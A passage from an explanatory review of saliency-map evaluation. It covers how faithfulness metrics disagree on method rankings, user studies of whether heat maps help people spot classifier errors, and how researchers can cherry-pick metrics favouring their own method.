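The rankings under weak noise are better evidence of a fault. Faithfulness correlation gave a saliency method the same rank before and after the noise in about 33 per cent of cases, which is what ranking the three methods at random would achieve. Pixel flipping did so in about 71 per cent. The three methods were all based on gradients and may have been nearly tied, but a metric that ranks them no more consistently than chance is no use for choosing between them.

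### Seventeen methods and twenty metrics

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 saliency methods on 20 metrics. The study produced about 327,000 maps for photographs, medical scans and other images, three-dimensional volumes, and point clouds. Eleven metrics were meant to measure faithfulness, six measured robustness (whether a map stays stable under small changes) and three measured complexity (whether it is concise).

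They tested whether metrics for the same criterion agreed on a method's rank more closely than random rankings would. On images, the metrics usually agreed about three methods based on Shapley values. For four others, including occlusion and gradient times input, agreement was significantly better than chance in only about 27 per cent of cases. Average disagreement hardly depended on the network or the dataset, so the instability that Tomsett and colleagues found is unlikely to be peculiar to their small network.

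The most extreme conflict concerned LRP attention, a method for transformers. On images, it ranked first of the 17 methods on pixel flipping, region perturbation and ROAD, 16th on two other faithfulness metrics and last on sufficiency. The conflict probably arose both because some metrics are unreliable and because they measure different things. Faithfulness correlation, which gave one of the 16th places, did no better than chance in the ImageNet test of MetaQuantus. Sufficiency and deletion measure different things, and Shanklin and colleagues proved that three such measures can conflict even when calculated exactly.

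Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and reporting the average and spread of each method's ranks. By that standard, they favour Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many reference images. It did consistently well on faithfulness and robustness but came last on all three complexity metrics for images. They distrust the complexity metrics because each one treats pixels separately and so rates the compact regions of Grad-CAM as complex.

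Averaging reduces the influence of one odd metric, but it can't remove a fault that many metrics share. At least six of the eleven faithfulness metrics remove or restore parts of the input, so an error from distribution shift could enter the average six times. The comparison also left out human annotations and planted answers, so it can't show whether the faithfulness metrics agree with outside standards.

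Klein and colleagues found no substantial improvement in faithfulness from VarGrad or SmoothGrad, whereas VarGrad greatly improved the basic methods on ROAR. ROAR's bias toward compact masks could explain the difference, since VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, but the two experiments also used different networks and metrics.

More recent work hasn't resolved the conflict. Sarpong and Commey say that evaluations on the same benchmarks still reach incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

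### Do automatic scores predict help to people?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether maps that score well also help people catch a network's mistakes. Participants saw a photograph, the label that a ResNet-34 gave it and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Most groups also saw one kind of explanation:

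- a Grad-CAM map;
- an extremal perturbation map, which marks the regions that best preserve the label's score;
- a heat map from a salient-object detector, which finds prominent objects without using the classifier;
- the three training images with the predicted label that the network represented most similarly to the photograph.

The main study had 320 lay participants, 161 for ImageNet and 159 for photographs of 120 dog breeds. After five practice questions with feedback, each answered 40 questions, ten of which were only attention checks. For each dataset, the researchers chose 150 photographs that the network had labelled correctly, 150 that it had mislabelled and 150 that they had altered slightly to make it fail. The table shows participants' average accuracy in per cent.

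| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest examples | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the nearest examples were significantly better than Grad-CAM and the object detector. On dogs, the nearest examples and extremal perturbation were significantly worse than no explanation. The object detector did about as well as Grad-CAM on both datasets, so people gained no measurable advantage from what Grad-CAM revealed about this classifier.

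Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on unaltered photographs in their usual proportions. On ImageNet, the classifier alone, accepting only labels above a confidence threshold, was right 80.8 per cent of the time. People who saw only its confidence reached 84.8 per cent, and heat maps raised this to as much as 88.8. On dogs, people with heat maps did worse than the classifier's 81.1 per cent, but so did people without them, so the maps were not the only cause. People shown the nearest examples reached 82.9 per cent on dogs. They had done badly in the full dog experiment because a third of its photographs were altered, and they often accepted the wrong breed when they saw similar-looking dogs.

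In a smaller study of 11 machine-learning researchers, the six who used nearest examples scored 76.7 per cent and the five who used Grad-CAM scored 68.0 per cent. With 330 answers in total, that difference is less than twice its standard error.

The team then compared people's accuracy with three automatic scores: IoU, the pointing game, and whether a box around the marked region matched a box drawn by a person. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for the other combinations of method and dataset.

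These scores all measure fit with human boxes, so the result doesn't show whether deletion tests or ROAR predict usefulness. The correlations are probably too low, because only about two people answered for each combination of image and explanation, which makes the accuracy for a single image very noisy. If the true accuracy averages 80 per cent and varies between images with a standard deviation of 15 points, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.2. A weak link may therefore exist, but nothing here suggests that boxes can replace a user study. This result fits the second explanation, since overlapping with a box is different from helping a user.

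In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) gave 62 people and a network the same masked photographs of happy or angry faces. The masks kept only the 5 to 60 per cent of pixels that a saliency method scored highest. Participants named the emotion or said they weren't sure. They did best with guided backpropagation, next best with layer-wise relevance propagation and worst with the plain gradient. The network's accuracy on the masked faces gave no clear ranking of the methods.

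The comparison uses ranks, with no correlation coefficient, and the faces came from only ten photographs, so it gives limited support to the title's claim that the two kinds of metric "are not correlated". Participants judged the faces rather than the network. Guided backpropagation tends to preserve outlines, which help people recognise a smile whether or not the network uses them. The human ranking therefore measures how recognisable the remaining pixels are, while distribution shift may have made the network's ranking less clear.

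Even two measures of human opinion can give different results. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, had ten people mark the most representative areas of each photograph and combined the marks into a graded mask. They scored Grad-CAM maps of 100 cat and dog photographs against these masks and against plain outlines of the animals. Separately, 200 people rated the maps from 1 to 10.

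| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Graded masks and outlines | 0.896 |
| Graded masks and ratings | 0.428 |
| Outlines and ratings | 0.268 |

The correlation is high partly because Mohseni and colleagues trimmed the graded masks to the same outlines. The ratings agree better with the graded masks, probably because people care more about a cat's face than its flank. But the ratings also reflect the raters' habits, since they judged a map more harshly for missing part of the animal than for marking background. These differences don't have to mean that any of the standards is faulty. None of them tests whether the maps are faithful, which Mohseni and colleagues assume from the start.

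*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found a similar mismatch for counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to get another output. The seven automatic metrics it tested agreed only weakly with human ratings, and the relationship depended on the dataset. More diverse explanations got lower ratings on one dataset and higher ratings on another. The study didn't test heat maps, but it makes it less likely that the weak agreement found in 2021 was peculiar to them.

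### Choosing a metric that favours the method

When metrics conflict, authors can find one that favours their own method. In Klein and colleagues' image results, layer-wise relevance propagation ranked first of 17 methods on sufficiency but 11th or lower on each of the other ten faithfulness metrics, so a paper that reported only sufficiency could truthfully present it as the best method.

A method with no merit would often rank near the top on at least one metric by chance. If its rank among 17 methods were random and independent on each of eleven metrics, it would have a probability of 1 − (16/17)^11, or about 49 per cent, of coming first on at least one, and about 88 per cent of finishing in the top three on at least one. Real metrics are not independent, which lowers these figures, but authors can also choose the filling, the order of removal, the dataset and the network, which raises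 them.

Authors who expect their method to work may sincerely conclude that a metric is flawed if it ranks the method last, and they can cite published flaws in any metric. Cai and colleagues, for example, rejected ROAR partly because it ranked integrated gradients below methods they expected to do worse. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of LIME variants, finds that many papers test only some of the relevant criteria, so it is unclear whether the methods they propose are better.

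Examples are even easier to select than metrics. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) describes how authors often support their own method with examples that match human understanding. One example compares three heat maps of the phrase "used to be my favorite" from a restaurant review. A reader knows the phrase is negative and so prefers the map that marks it as negative, but the network may have treated "favorite" as positive.

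Tomsett and colleagues recommend that authors use several metrics and compare any new metric directly with older ones. Under Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist, authors would also state assumptions such as the reference image and how they altered inputs. Readers could then see which filling a paper used, but not how many others its authors had tried. To rule out selective reporting, authors would have to name the metric and its settings before seeing any results.
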